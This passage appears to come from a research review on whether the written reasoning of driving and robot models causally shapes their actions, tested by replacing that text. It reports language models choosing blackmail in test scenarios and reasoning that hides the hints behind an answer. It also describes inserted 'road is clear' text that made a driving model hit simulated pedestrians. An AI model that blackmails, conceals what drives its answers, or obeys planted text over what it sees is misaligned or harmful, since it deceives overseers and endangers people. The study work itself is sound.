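If the tester removes information from the reasoning text and lets the model rewrite what follows, the model may put the information back. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, observed this in language models that reason at length. They regenerated the text until the removed idea stayed out of it before measuring the effect. Without this step, deleting a red light from the scene description might seem to have no effect just because the model mentions it again in the next sentence.

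### When no effect is misleading

If the plan doesn't change, the image may already supply the same information as the text. Consider a planner that brakes if either the image or the text gives a reason to brake:

| Image | Original text | Replacement | Brakes with original | Brakes with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Stop | Continue | Yes | Yes |
| Clear road | Continue | Stop | No | Yes |

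The test needs both kinds of scene, because the first alone would suggest that the planner never uses its text, and the second alone would suggest that the text controls it completely. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests on empty roads, where no obstacle competed with the inserted text, and then added tests with real obstacles.

Trinh and colleagues solved the problem with ten robot tasks that share one scene. The image is compatible with all ten goals, so the robot needs language to identify the right one. They gave the robot an instruction that named the wrong object and inserted reasoning text that named the right one. If the robot pursued the right goal, that goal could only have come from the inserted text. This is a strong test of whether text can influence the robot, but it doesn't show how much the text matters when the image makes the goal obvious.

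The action may also have no room to change. A stationary car can't slow down, so inserting "stop" has no visible effect even if the model follows its text perfectly.

### When an effect is misleading

A plan may change because the new text is unlike anything the model has processed before. Rows of dots and sentences cut off midway are obvious examples, but a fluent sentence can also be unusual for a particular model. Paraphrases control for this only if they are about as unusual as the other edits, so a fluent paraphrase is a poor control for shuffled words.

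Unnatural text can also make reliance look smaller than it is. Macar and colleagues gave language models scenarios in which the models sometimes resorted to blackmail, and added sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns to the models' reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts usually had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. When the model itself generated sentences at that point with the same intended meaning, they had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

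The models in that experiment could keep reasoning after the insertion, and they often ignored or quickly overruled the unnatural sentences. The bias may be smaller for a driving model that writes one sentence and then plans, because it can't write further reasoning after the replacement. Still, the best replacement is probably text the model could have written itself.

Testers should be able to find replacement texts that are in the model's own style and refer to the current scene. When Karnik and colleagues sampled several reasoning texts for the same scene, some contradicted each other. A tester could take two of these texts with opposite decisions and insert each in turn. However, a model is most likely to contradict itself in ambiguous scenes, where the reasoning text may influence the action more than usual.

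Unfamiliar images can also increase the influence of the text. Licensing restrictions kept Nguyen and colleagues from testing the Alpamayo models on familiar images, so they used CARLA, where the models may have relied more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of the effects as an upper limit, but they expect the direction to be the same on real roads. Manalu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by testing the models on real recordings in the format the models were built for.

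### Where the method comes from

The standard replacement tests come from research on language models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied four of them to a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Each test addressed a reason the written reasoning might not reflect how the model reached its answer.

In one study, researchers cut the reasoning short, and in a separate test they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may have settled on it before it finished reasoning. The results varied greatly between tasks. Cutting the reasoning short changed the answer over 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy science questions.

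They then replaced the reasoning with dots to test whether the model benefited only from the extra computation that more tokens allow. The dots did not improve accuracy. Finally, they paraphrased the reasoning in case its exact wording contained a hidden code. Accuracy stayed about the same, so a code was unlikely. Researchers who study driving now use paraphrases as a baseline for other edits.

The tasks may differ because the model relied on its reasoning when it couldn't answer well without it. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%, but it got 96% of the easy science questions right with or without reasoning. A set of logic questions fits this explanation less well, because reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other task except algebra. So in language models too, reasoning can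 influence answers without making them much more accurate.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, from the same year, Turpin, Michael and colleagues changed the model's input instead of its reasoning. They added example questions that favoured a particular answer. As Lanham and colleagues describe it, the model's answers followed this bias, but its reasoning justified them on other grounds without mentioning the examples. According to Nguyen and colleagues, these hidden cues shifted answers by up to 36%.

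This approach can reveal that an explanation is incomplete, but it doesn't measure whether the written reasoning affected the answer. Lanham and colleagues' approach does, though it can't show that the reasoning mentions every important influence.

### What these tests can establish

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) planted hints, such as a professor's opinion, and selected the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer. In at least 80% of these cases, the reasoning didn't mention the hint. When they replaced this reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed again, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. Reasoning that leaves out an important influence can therefore still affect the answer.

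They also separated two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $x$ be the original question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. The model writes reasoning $c$ for the original and $c_h$ for the version with the hint, and $p_h$ is the probability of the suggested answer. The average direct and indirect effects are

$$\mathrm{NDE}=\mathbb E\big[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\big],\qquad \mathrm{NIE}=\mathbb E\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big]$$

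Suppose the answer suggested by the hint starts with a probability of 10%. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. Keeping the original question but replacing the reasoning with the text written for the hinted version raises it from 10% to 25%, so the indirect effect is 15 points. For the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in every combination of task and smaller model they tested.

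Their automatic judge was poor at recognising whether the reasoning mentioned a hint, but the results of the dots test held when they kept only reasoning with none of the hint's words.

Inserting a driving decision from another scene resembles measuring an indirect effect, because the current images stay the same while the model receives text it wrote in response to different images.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) examined how well such tests work. They changed facts stored in language models so that two versions gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, both versions would answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one because it treated her as a researcher and the other because it treated her as a lawyer. A good test should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the version being tested.

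None of the tests reliably gave the right explanation the higher score, which choosing at random would do half the time. The dots test succeeded in 82% of fact-checking cases with one model but only 28% with another. Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, but it beat chance in only five of eight combinations of model and task. Some failures may be due to the experiment, because the changes to the models' knowledge didn't always seem to work.

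Tests that measured how much an answer's probability changed did much better than tests that recorded only whether the answer changed. Part of this advantage arises because the scoring counts ties as failures, and yes-or-no tests often produce ties. The result still favours measuring the change in the car's trajectory in metres over recording only whether its manoeuvre changed.

These results are less of a problem for tests of causal reliance than for tests of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava asked whether a test could identify the model's real reason, while a replacement test in driving is only meant to measure whether the text affects the plan. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent way to observe a model's real reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, try to get closer to that reasoning by removing concepts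 from a model's internal computation and measuring how much the probability of its answer falls.

Researchers still use the original four tests. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), for example, uses them to compare reasoning across languages. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes the results easier to interpret by using tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate text. One such task uses a marking scheme that adds up the points for each part of a student's answer. If the researchers change the points for one part, they know what the new total should be, so they can check both whether the model's answer changes and whether it changes to the correct total.

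Driving text rarely specifies an exact trajectory, since many trajectories are consistent with "slow down". A tester can still decide before the experiment whether each new text should make the plan shorter or longer, or move it left or right, and then count how often the plan changes as predicted.

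## What text replacement found in driving models

Two research groups have replaced the reasoning text of several driving models. In each study, Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to the meaning of its text than did the model whose text and actions agreed most often. A third test, on a single scene, found no response in Alpamayo 1.5.

### ORION responds to text but not to its meaning

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION on two empty roads in the CARLA simulator, one urban and one suburban. They replaced its scene description, its list of important objects and its recommended action. They measured how far the planned path reached after three seconds and compared this with the path ORION planned from its own text.

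One replacement text described a pedestrian in the lane 10 metres ahead and recommended slowing down and stopping. On the urban road, it lengthened ORION's planned path by 0.19 metres. Text describing a red light lengthened the path by 0.22 metres, and text describing an animal in the lane lengthened it by 0.21 metres. When the car followed the altered plans in closed-loop drives, its average speed rose from 23 to 29 km/h, even though the text recommended stopping.

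One text also slowed the car down. ORION had written it at a moment when it braked, and inserting it throughout the drive shortened the planned path by 0.43 metres. This is weak evidence that ORION acts on its reasoning. The text recommended keeping the current speed, although it mentioned a stationary car 30 metres ahead, and shuffling its words shortened the path by almost the same amount, 0.42 metres.

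Replacing each answer with repetitions of the word "depicts" could have an even larger effect. With 150 repetitions per answer, the path became 3.7 metres shorter, nearly nine times the effect of ORION's own text.

| Inserted text | Path at 3 s, urban | Path at 3 s, suburban | Closed-loop speed, urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION's own text | 0.00 m | 0.00 m | 6.45 m/s |
| Pedestrian in the lane, stop | +0.19 m | +0.09 m | 8.17 m/s |
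| Red light, stop | +0.22 m | +0.13 m | 8.18 m/s |
| Car ahead, keep speed | +0.22 m | +0.09 m | 8.13 m/s |
| Clear road, accelerate | +0.17 m | +0.12 m | 6.35 m/s |
| Text from a braking moment | −0.43 m | −0.31 m | 5.43 m/s |
| The same text, shuffled | −0.42 m | −0.24 m | 5.41 m/s |
| "depicts" 3 times | +0.23 m | +0.26 m | 8.18 m/s |
| "depicts" 100 times | −1.22 m | −2.44 m | 4.17 m/s |
| "depicts" 150 times | −3.72 m | −5.32 m | 3.53 m/s |

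The pedestrian text and the car text give the cleanest test of whether a text's meaning affects the path, because their scene descriptions are identical. They differ only in the object and the recommendation, which is to stop in one text and to keep a constant speed in the other. The resulting paths differ by 3 centimetres on the urban road and by about a millimetre on the suburban one.

Length clearly matters, but it doesn't fully explain the results. The text about accelerating and the text from the braking moment are about equally long, yet they moved the path in opposite directions. On the urban road, repeating "depicts" fifty times shortened the path by only 0.09 metres, compared with 0.40 metres for thirty repetitions.

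When the researchers changed one part of the text from braking moments at a time, the scene description usually mattered most. At many moments, changing the list of objects and the recommendation made no difference. The description was mostly generic remarks about buildings, clear weather and a smooth road. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION had learned to associate certain patterns in the text with certain paths, and that these patterns look arbitrary without access to the training data.

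Unfamiliar images can't explain this result, because ORION's training data came from CARLA. ORION's high agreement score therefore seems to come mainly from a common cause of its reasoning text and its actions.

### Alpamayo 1.5 follows instructions about speed

Nguyen and colleagues replaced Alpamayo 1.5's single sentence of reasoning with an instruction to stop for a pedestrian, to stop for a stationary car, or to accelerate because the road was clear. The model's driving changed in the instructed direction. The first two columns of results below show the average change in the planned path after two seconds, and the last column shows the change in the distance the car covered in closed-loop driving.

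| Inserted text | Plan at 2 s, urban | Plan at 2 s, suburban | Distance driven after 5.9 s, urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own text | 0.00 m | 0.00 m | −0.6 m |
| Accelerate | +0.08 m | +0.23 m | +0.2 m |
| Stop for the pedestrian | −0.35 m | −0.33 m | −14.9 m |
| Stop for the stationary car | −0.39 m | −0.33 m | −20.1 m |

The plan changes were statistically significant even when the researchers treated each drive as a single case. In closed-loop driving, both instructions to stop had clear effects, but the results for "accelerate" and for the model's own text were compatible with no effect.

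The opposite responses to "stop" and "accelerate" are good evidence that something about the meaning matters. However, the published Alpamayo tests don't include the shuffled text that was informative for ORION, and the two instructions to stop differ only in the obstacle they name. A model that had learned to slow down whenever the word "stop" appeared would produce the same results.

The instruction to stop had only a small effect on a single plan. It shortened the path by 0.39 metres over two seconds, which corresponds to steady braking at about 0.2 metres per second squared. A driver who intended to stop might brake ten times as hard, which would shorten the path by about 4 metres.

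The effect was much larger in closed-loop driving. A loss of 20.1 metres after 5.9 seconds corresponds to steady braking of about 1.2 metres per second squared, six times as much as in the single plans. The effect probably grew because each new plan took the car's reduced speed as an input. The 20.1 metres shows how much the text can matter in practice, but it overstates the text's direct influence on each plan.

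A failure on the suburban road provides more natural evidence. Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four drives while its text described speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. When the researchers replaced this text with the instruction to accelerate, the car completed the route in every trial, so the mistaken text had apparently helped keep the car stuck.

### When the text contradicts a real obstacle

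Nguyen and colleagues also put real obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 and kept inserting text that described the road as clear and told the car to accelerate. The model always stopped when it used its own text.

| Obstacle | Trials in which the inserted text overrode the stop |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

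In the seven trials where the model followed the text over the images, the car hit the pedestrian. These trials are the study's strongest evidence that the text can control behaviour that matters, because the images showed a good reason to stop, and the model normally did.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold of visual salience, meaning the text can override an obstacle only if the obstacle doesn't stand out too much. Four trials per row are too few for the difference between the two pedestrian positions to mean anything. The difference between pedestrians and the stopped car is more convincing. If all 12 trials had been equally likely to end in a crash, the seven crashes would all have involved pedestrians only about 1% of the time.

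But a stopped car differs from a pedestrian in more than salience. Alpamayo 1.5 might recognise simulated cars better than simulated people, or might have learned to treat a blocked lane differently. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold probably depends on size, distance and contrast.

These crashes show why a model isn't always safer when it relies more on its reasoning. If it acts on its text, a false sentence such as "the road is clear" can cause an accident. ORION was largely immune to this danger, but its text was a poor explanation of its driving, and the number of words in the text could change its speed.

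### How much weaker the effect is in Alpamayo R1

Nguyen and colleagues describe the effects in Alpamayo R1 as three to five times weaker than in Alpamayo 1.5. Their tables show a much wider range:

| Inserted text | Alpamayo 1.5, urban | Alpamayo R1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | +0.083 m | +0.051 m | 1.6 |
| Stop for the pedestrian | −0.346 m | −0.043 m | 8.0 |
| Stop for the stationary car | −0.391 m | −0.066 m | 5.9 |

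The table for R1 doesn't include the road. If the suburban results for Alpamayo 1.5 are the right comparison, the ratios are 4.6, 7.8 and 5.0. In either case, R1 responded far less to instructions to stop, but no single factor describes the difference well.

The evidence that R1 responded at all is also weaker. All three effects were in the expected direction, with p-values of 0.037, 0.025 and 0.008. A simple correction for testing three texts multiplies each p-value by three, and only the p-value for the stationary-car text then stays below the usual threshold of 0.05.

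The standardised effect sizes in the same tables, which divide the average effect by its standard deviation, do not appear to be comparable between the two models. The R1 value uses the variation between averages for whole drives, while the Alpamayo 1.5 value appears to use the much larger variation between individual plans. The values for the stationary-car text, −1.08 for R1 and −1.04 for Alpamayo 1.5, could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the models are equally responsive.

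The researchers credit RL post-training for Alpamayo 1.5's stronger response. That may be right, but the model also differs from R1 in other ways. R1 drove too erratically in CARLA for a clean closed-loop comparison.

### Changing the text on real recordings

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu and colleagues used real recordings instead of a simulator. They tested AutoVLA and ORION on nuScenes recordings from DriveLM, and AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models on PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of recorded drives.

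The table shows the average displacement (ADE) in metres after each edit. All columns except the last have the effect of a paraphrase subtracted.

| Model and recordings | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
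| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Alpamayo 1.5 is the only model that responded strongly to all three changes of decision, with effects 14 to 19% as large as the effect of blanking its cameras. Because it responded to all three, a quirk of one wording is unlikely to explain the effects. This partly makes up for the lack of shuffled text in the simulator tests.

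Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text changed its plan barely more than paraphrasing the text did. The model can apparently plan much the same path without written reasoning, presumably because the images and past motion usually supply the same information. The text begins to matter when it conflicts with them. This fits the "both routes" arrangement. It also means that whether the reasoning drives the action depends on the comparison, since replacing a decision with a different one changes the plan considerably but removing the reasoning doesn't.

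Freely rewriting the decision in Alpamayo R1's text changed its plan, but negating the decision or replacing it with one from another scene had only a slight effect. If R1 consistently used the decision in its text, all three changes should have moved the plan. The effect in Alpamayo 1.5 was 1.3 times as large as in R1 for the rewritten decision, 5.9 times for the negated one and 6.8 times for the one from another scene. The simulator tests gave a similarly wide range. Both studies suggest that the newer model responds more to meaning, but neither supports a single figure for how much more.

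R1's plans also moved by 0.219 metres when the researchers deleted its text, but by only 0.027 metres when they replaced it with filler of the same length. R1 seems to need something where the text normally goes, even meaningless filler.

#### Whether AutoVLA ignores meaning

Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning text or replacing it with filler had larger effects than any change to the decision stated in it, on both sets of recordings. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the presence of text affects AutoVLA more than most of the text's content does.

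However, the edits that changed the decision altered only AutoVLA's stated reason for its action and left its scene description in place, while the deletion and filler edits appear to have removed the whole text. AutoVLA may therefore depend on the meaning of its scene description.

ORION's results have a similar weakness, because the edits probably didn't change its recommendation. But Nguyen and colleagues replaced all of ORION's answers and also found that their meaning had little influence on its actions. The two studies used different images, edits and measures, so their agreement about ORION is fairly convincing. No comparable test exists for AutoVLA.

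### Stated left and right

Manalu and colleagues also checked how well the models' original text matched their planned paths. They selected scenes in which the text committed to moving left or right, and recorded which side the path ended on. They also compared the median endpoints for "left" and "right". ORION had too few such scenes to draw a conclusion.

| Model and recordings | Path ended on the stated side | Gap between median endpoints |
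|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's text therefore predicts the direction of its path very well, even though changing the stated reason barely changes the path. As with ORION, the text and the path could agree because they share a common cause, here the route instruction.

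In the two Alpamayo models, an unedited "left" or "right" in the reasoning text predicted the path's direction no better than a coin toss. Yet Alpamayo 1.5 responded more consistently to changes in the text's meaning than any other model in the study. Taken at face value, this means that editing its text changes its plans.

#### Why the endpoint can mislead

The side of the endpoint is a fair measure of a turn at a junction, where the car ends up many metres to one side. It is much less suitable for a nudge, such as moving half a metre to the left to pass a parked truck. The car may return to the middle of its lane before the 6.4-second plan ends, and the endpoint would then show no sign of the nudge, even if the model had carried it out perfectly.

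Bends in the road cause an even larger problem. If the car travels a distance $L$ along a bend of radius $R$, the road carries it sideways by approximately

$$\frac{L^2}{2R}$$

At 8 metres per second, a car covers about 50 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, it ends up $50^2/1000=2.5$ metres to the right. A car that also nudged half a metre to the left would still finish 2 metres to the right, and the measure would count this as a contradiction.

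The published examples for Alpamayo 1.5 are nudges, including one around construction barriers. On PhysicalAI-AV, Alpamayo 1.5 committed to a side in 155 scenes and AutoVLA in only 74, possibly because Alpamayo also mentions small movements within a lane. The comparison between the models may therefore partly reflect the difference between nudges and turns.

The gap of only 0.01 metres between the median endpoints doesn't rule out an effect of the text either. Suppose bends and turns give the endpoints a standard deviation of 3 metres, and half of the 155 texts say "left". The gap between the two medians would then typically vary by about 0.6 metres through chance alone, which could easily hide a real difference of half a metre.

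Yu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they built automatic monitors for Alpamayo 1.5. In raw coordinates, following a curve can look like a lane change, so they measured each path relative to the map lane it followed most closely. They scored four language-model judges using F1, which combines the share of inconsistent cases a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62 with raw coordinates and between 0.65 and 0.82 with the lane information.

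The 74% consistency they found by hand includes statements about speed, so it doesn't show how often Alpamayo 1.5 carries out a nudge. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the model contradicts its stated direction in more than half of all cases. A better test would measure the largest sideways movement relative to the lane and count it as left or right only if it exceeds a small minimum.

### A single scene with no response

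*CausalDriveBench* reached the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5 from a small replacement test. The test used one nuScenes scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. The researchers inserted five different reasoning texts. One warned of a pedestrian, one ordered an emergency stop at a red light, and the other three called for accelerating, turning left and turning right.

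The five paths Alpamayo 1.5 planned stayed together, although they should have spread out if the model acted on its text. It still showed no visible response to the text when the researchers hid the camera images, the car's past motion, or both. OpenREAD, another driving model, began to respond to the text when they hid the images, and responded more when they also hid the past motion.

*CausalDriveBench* concludes that the part of Alpamayo 1.5 that produces the trajectory never uses the written reasoning. The test can't support such a general claim because it covers one scene, and the published result is a visual comparison of plotted paths without measured displacements. The effect that Manalu and colleagues found corresponds to a change in acceleration of about 0.1 metres per second squared, which would be hard to see in such a plot. It would move the end of a three-second path by 0.45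 metres, or 1.5% of the path's length if the car travels 30 metres.

This explanation works less well for the tests without images or past motion, where the text should have had much more influence. A replacement procedure that left the old stored states in place could explain those results. The description of the test doesn't mention an own-text control or a check that the stored states had changed. No one has demonstrated such a fault, but two other studies found that the same model does respond to replaced text.

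Other evidence also suggests that driving models use the text to some extent. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* used 100 recorded clips to estimate how much the trajectory objective of Alpamayo 1.5 depended on different parts of its language model. In the later layers, the importance was spread over images, text and past motion. These estimates show that the model doesn't compute the trajectory from images and past motion alone, but they don't show that it uses the meaning of its reasoning. Some of the important text belonged to the prompt.

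The same study shrank the model by removing parts of it, using different methods. When the model was cut by 24%, several of the resulting versions drove about as well as the best one but were far worse at answering questions about driving. When it was cut by 30%, the only version whose reasoning remained intact also drove much better than the rest. A model can therefore lose considerable language ability and still drive well, up to a point. But removing parts of a network can damage reasoning and driving separately, so this test isn't a substitute for replacing the text.

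### Comparing the findings on Alpamayo 1.5

The three studies seem to report a strong effect, a modest effect and no effect:

| Study | Images | Cases | Result for Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | CARLA simulator | Two empty roads, with seven and five drives | "Stop" shortened plans by 0.33 to 0.39 m after 2 s |
| Manalu and colleagues | Real recordings in the model's own format | 349 scenes, three seeds each | New decisions moved endpoints by 1.65 to 2.09 m more than a paraphrase did |
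| *CausalDriveBench* | Real recordings from nuScenes | One scene, five texts | No visible change |

The first two results are closer in size than their descriptions suggest. On the urban road, the simulator results correspond to a change in acceleration of 0.17 to 0.20 metres per second squared. The endpoint displacements on real recordings correspond to 0.08 to 0.10 metres per second squared, about half as much, if they also came from a steady change over 6.4 seconds.

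This conversion is approximate. The displacement on real recordings can include steering as well as speed, and subtracting the effect of a paraphrase gives a conservative estimate. Some of the recorded scenes may also have left the car little room to respond. But the way the displacement grows over time supports the conversion. A constant difference in acceleration would make the average displacement one third of the final one, and the measured ratios are between 0.29 and 0.31.

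Unfamiliar images could explain the remaining factor of two. Nguyen and colleagues predicted that the effects would be smaller on familiar images, and the real recordings are consistent with that prediction. The same explanation doesn't work for *CausalDriveBench*, because its images weren't in the model's usual format either, and hiding them should have increased the text's influence further.

How large the effect seems also depends on what it is compared with. The simulator study emphasises statistical significance and the 20.1 metres that accumulated in closed-loop driving. Manalu and colleagues compare the effect of each text edit with that of blanking the cameras, and describe the connection between reasoning and action as weak. But blanking the cameras is an extreme change, so one sentence that has up to a fifth of its effect could equally be considered a substantial influence.

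Alpamayo 1.5 may also rely on its text more for speed than for steering, which would help explain why it follows "stop" but seems not to follow "nudge left". All the simulator texts concerned speed, while the edits on real recordings changed speed, direction or both. The evidence is indirect, because the published displacements don't separate movement along the road from movement across it, and the left-right test is poor at detecting nudges.

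The missing effect comes from a single scene, which can show that a model sometimes doesn't respond but can't outweigh the clear average response across 349 scenes. The simulator study is also limited, because its twelve open-loop drives covered only two roads.

The best-supported conclusion is that the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text partly influences its plans, most clearly their speed. Repeating the test on real recordings, with signed displacements measured separately along and across the lane, would show whether the meaning also influences steering.

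## What text replacement found in robot manipulation

Text replacement works better as a test in some simulated robot tasks than in driving, because the images in those tasks don't show what the robot is supposed to do. Two research groups tested the same robot model, DeepThinkVLA, on tasks from the LIBERO collection. One found that the model's reasoning text could redirect the robot, but the other found that changing the text made no detectable difference to the robot's success.

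### What the scene gives away in LIBERO

*LIBERO* (2023) introduced simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. An instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" states the goal, and the simulator checks whether the robot achieved it. Researchers usually report results for four suites of ten tasks each.

All ten tasks in the LIBERO-Goal suite share one scene, so only language specifies whether the robot should turn on the stove, open a drawer or put the wine bottle on the rack.

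In the other suites, the scene reveals much more about the task. Each LIBERO-Object task has its own scene, and the goal is always to put a particular object in a basket. A model trained on these scenes can learn which object goes with which scene and ignore the instruction. In LIBERO-Spatial, the goal is always to put one of two identical bowls on a plate. The objects are arranged differently in each task, so the arrangement can reveal which bowl is meant. LIBERO-Long has longer tasks, and eight of its nine scenes are each used for only one task.

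*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT, a robot model that writes no reasoning, with unreadable instructions. The model succeeded in 100% of attempts in LIBERO-Object and 82 to 86% in LIBERO-Spatial, but only 10% in LIBERO-Goal. LIBERO-Goal has ten goals, so a robot that always pursued the same one would also score 10%.

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same with a much smaller model, which succeeded in 95.8% of LIBERO-Goal attempts with language and 9.2% without. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) confirms that OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction in LIBERO-Object, but reports a significant drop in success only in LIBERO-Long. That is hard to reconcile with the collapse the other two studies found in LIBERO-Goal.

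A robot that can succeed in LIBERO-Object without its instruction can probably also succeed there with false reasoning. LIBERO-Goal is a fairer test, but its instructions still state the goal, so the reasoning text can be redundant unless the tester also changes the instruction.

### How DeepThinkVLA uses its text

*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 2.9 billion parameters that writes a short passage about where the objects are and what to do next. It then outputs ten movements at once, each with three numbers for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The model can use the images, the instruction and the reasoning text to produce all 70 numbers, so the images and instruction can affect the movements directly as well as through the text. After the ten movements, it writes a new passage.

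The model first learned from recorded demonstrations with added reasoning text. RL post-training then rewarded it for completing tasks, with a small extra reward for using the right format. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning text.

Yin and colleagues tested the finished model with its reasoning masked, and also trained a version that never wrote any. These are the success rates after RL:

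| | LIBERO-Goal | All four suites |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| Trained with reasoning, text masked during the test | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Trained with reasoning, own text | 96.4% | 97.0% |

Training with reasoning improved the average by 3.2 points, and 2.7 of those points remained without the text. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training, as Tang and colleagues suggested for driving models.

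Random text lowered success much more than no text did, to 85.1% on average and 60.2% in LIBERO-Goal. Yin and colleagues explain this by proposing that the model uses its text when there is some and otherwise relies on what it has learned to do from the images. That would account for both results, although random text could also disrupt the model just by being unfamiliar.

Yin and colleagues also limited how the robot's joints could move, so familiar movements worked less well. Masking the text then reduced success from 72.6% to 68.8% in the version after RL, and from 64.8% to 60.5% in the version before RL, a slightly larger drop. They nevertheless take the drop after RL as evidence that RL made the text matter, and call the reasoning before RL "fake".

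### Setting the reasoning against the instruction

In the first version of their study, from March 2026, Trinh and colleagues edited DeepThinkVLA's reasoning in several ways across all 40 tasks. Replacing the names of objects reduced success by 19.3 points in LIBERO-Goal, but by only 3.2 points in LIBERO-Object. Shuffling the sentences or swapping words for their opposites, such as left for right or open for close, had almost no effect.

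The revised version, from October 2026, concentrates on LIBERO-Goal and changes the instruction too. To alter a text, the researchers replaced each object name with another from a list of 29, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the milk". They ran 600 episodes, or attempts at a task, for each of four combinations:

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
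| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Altered | The model's own, written from the altered instruction | 11.5% |
| Altered | Correct reasoning inserted | 59.3% |

The pre-registered test compared the last two rows. The instruction was equally wrong in both, and inserting correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.7 to 63.8. Success rose in all ten tasks. If the reasoning had no effect and success in each task were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of this would be $1/2^{10}=1/1024$, which gives the reported p-value of 0.001.

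This is strong evidence that DeepThinkVLA can act on its reasoning text. The text restored about 56% of the success that the altered instruction had cost:

$$\frac{59.3-11.5}{97.3-11.5}\approx0.56$$

Trinh and colleagues hypothesized that the reasoning, not the instruction, determines which object the robot handles. They predicted that with correct reasoning and a wrong instruction, the success rate would fall only 5 to 15 points short of the clean runs. It fell 38.0 points short, so they reported the prediction as falsified. The wrong instruction may have influenced the actions directly, or the model may have performed badly when given contradictory texts. Rewording the instruction without contradicting the reasoning would help separate these explanations.

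Altering the reasoning while leaving the instruction correct lowered performance by 20.8 points. This number is more relevant to normal use, where the instruction is usually right. The results also suggest that the instruction has more influence than the reasoning, since the robot did better with a correct instruction and false reasoning (76.5%) than with a false instruction and correct reasoning (59.3%). Trinh and colleagues don't rank the two, because ten tasks were too few to test the difference reliably and the two edits followed different schedules. The replacement names in the reasoning changed from episode to episode, while those in the instruction stayed the same for a whole run of a task.

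The averages also conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | Both correct | Altered reasoning only | Altered instruction | Altered instruction, correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove | 100% | 60% | 3% | 90% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 98% | 93% | 30% | 93% |
| Put the bowl on top of the cabinet | 97% | 98% | 0% | 72% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 92% | 53% | 0% | 10% |

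In the stove task, correct reasoning made up for almost all the harm from the wrong instruction. In the task with the wine bottle and the rack, correct reasoning hardly helped, even though false reasoning did harm.

#### What could bias these numbers

Inserting text has side effects of its own in this model, and Trinh and colleagues inserted text in only two of the four combinations. If inserting text reduces success, the harm from false reasoning is smaller than 20.8 points, and the benefit of correct reasoning is larger than 47.8 points.

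Some of the 47.8-point improvement may also have come from removing misleading reasoning rather than from the inserted text itself. Without the inserted text, the model wrote its own reasoning about the wrong object. With that reasoning gone, the model could have relied on the useful words left in the altered instruction, such as "turn on", which applies to only one task in the scene. Trinh and colleagues didn't run the altered instruction with no reasoning at all, so the size of this contribution is unknown. It is unlikely to explain most of the effect, because many of the other tasks share the verb "put".

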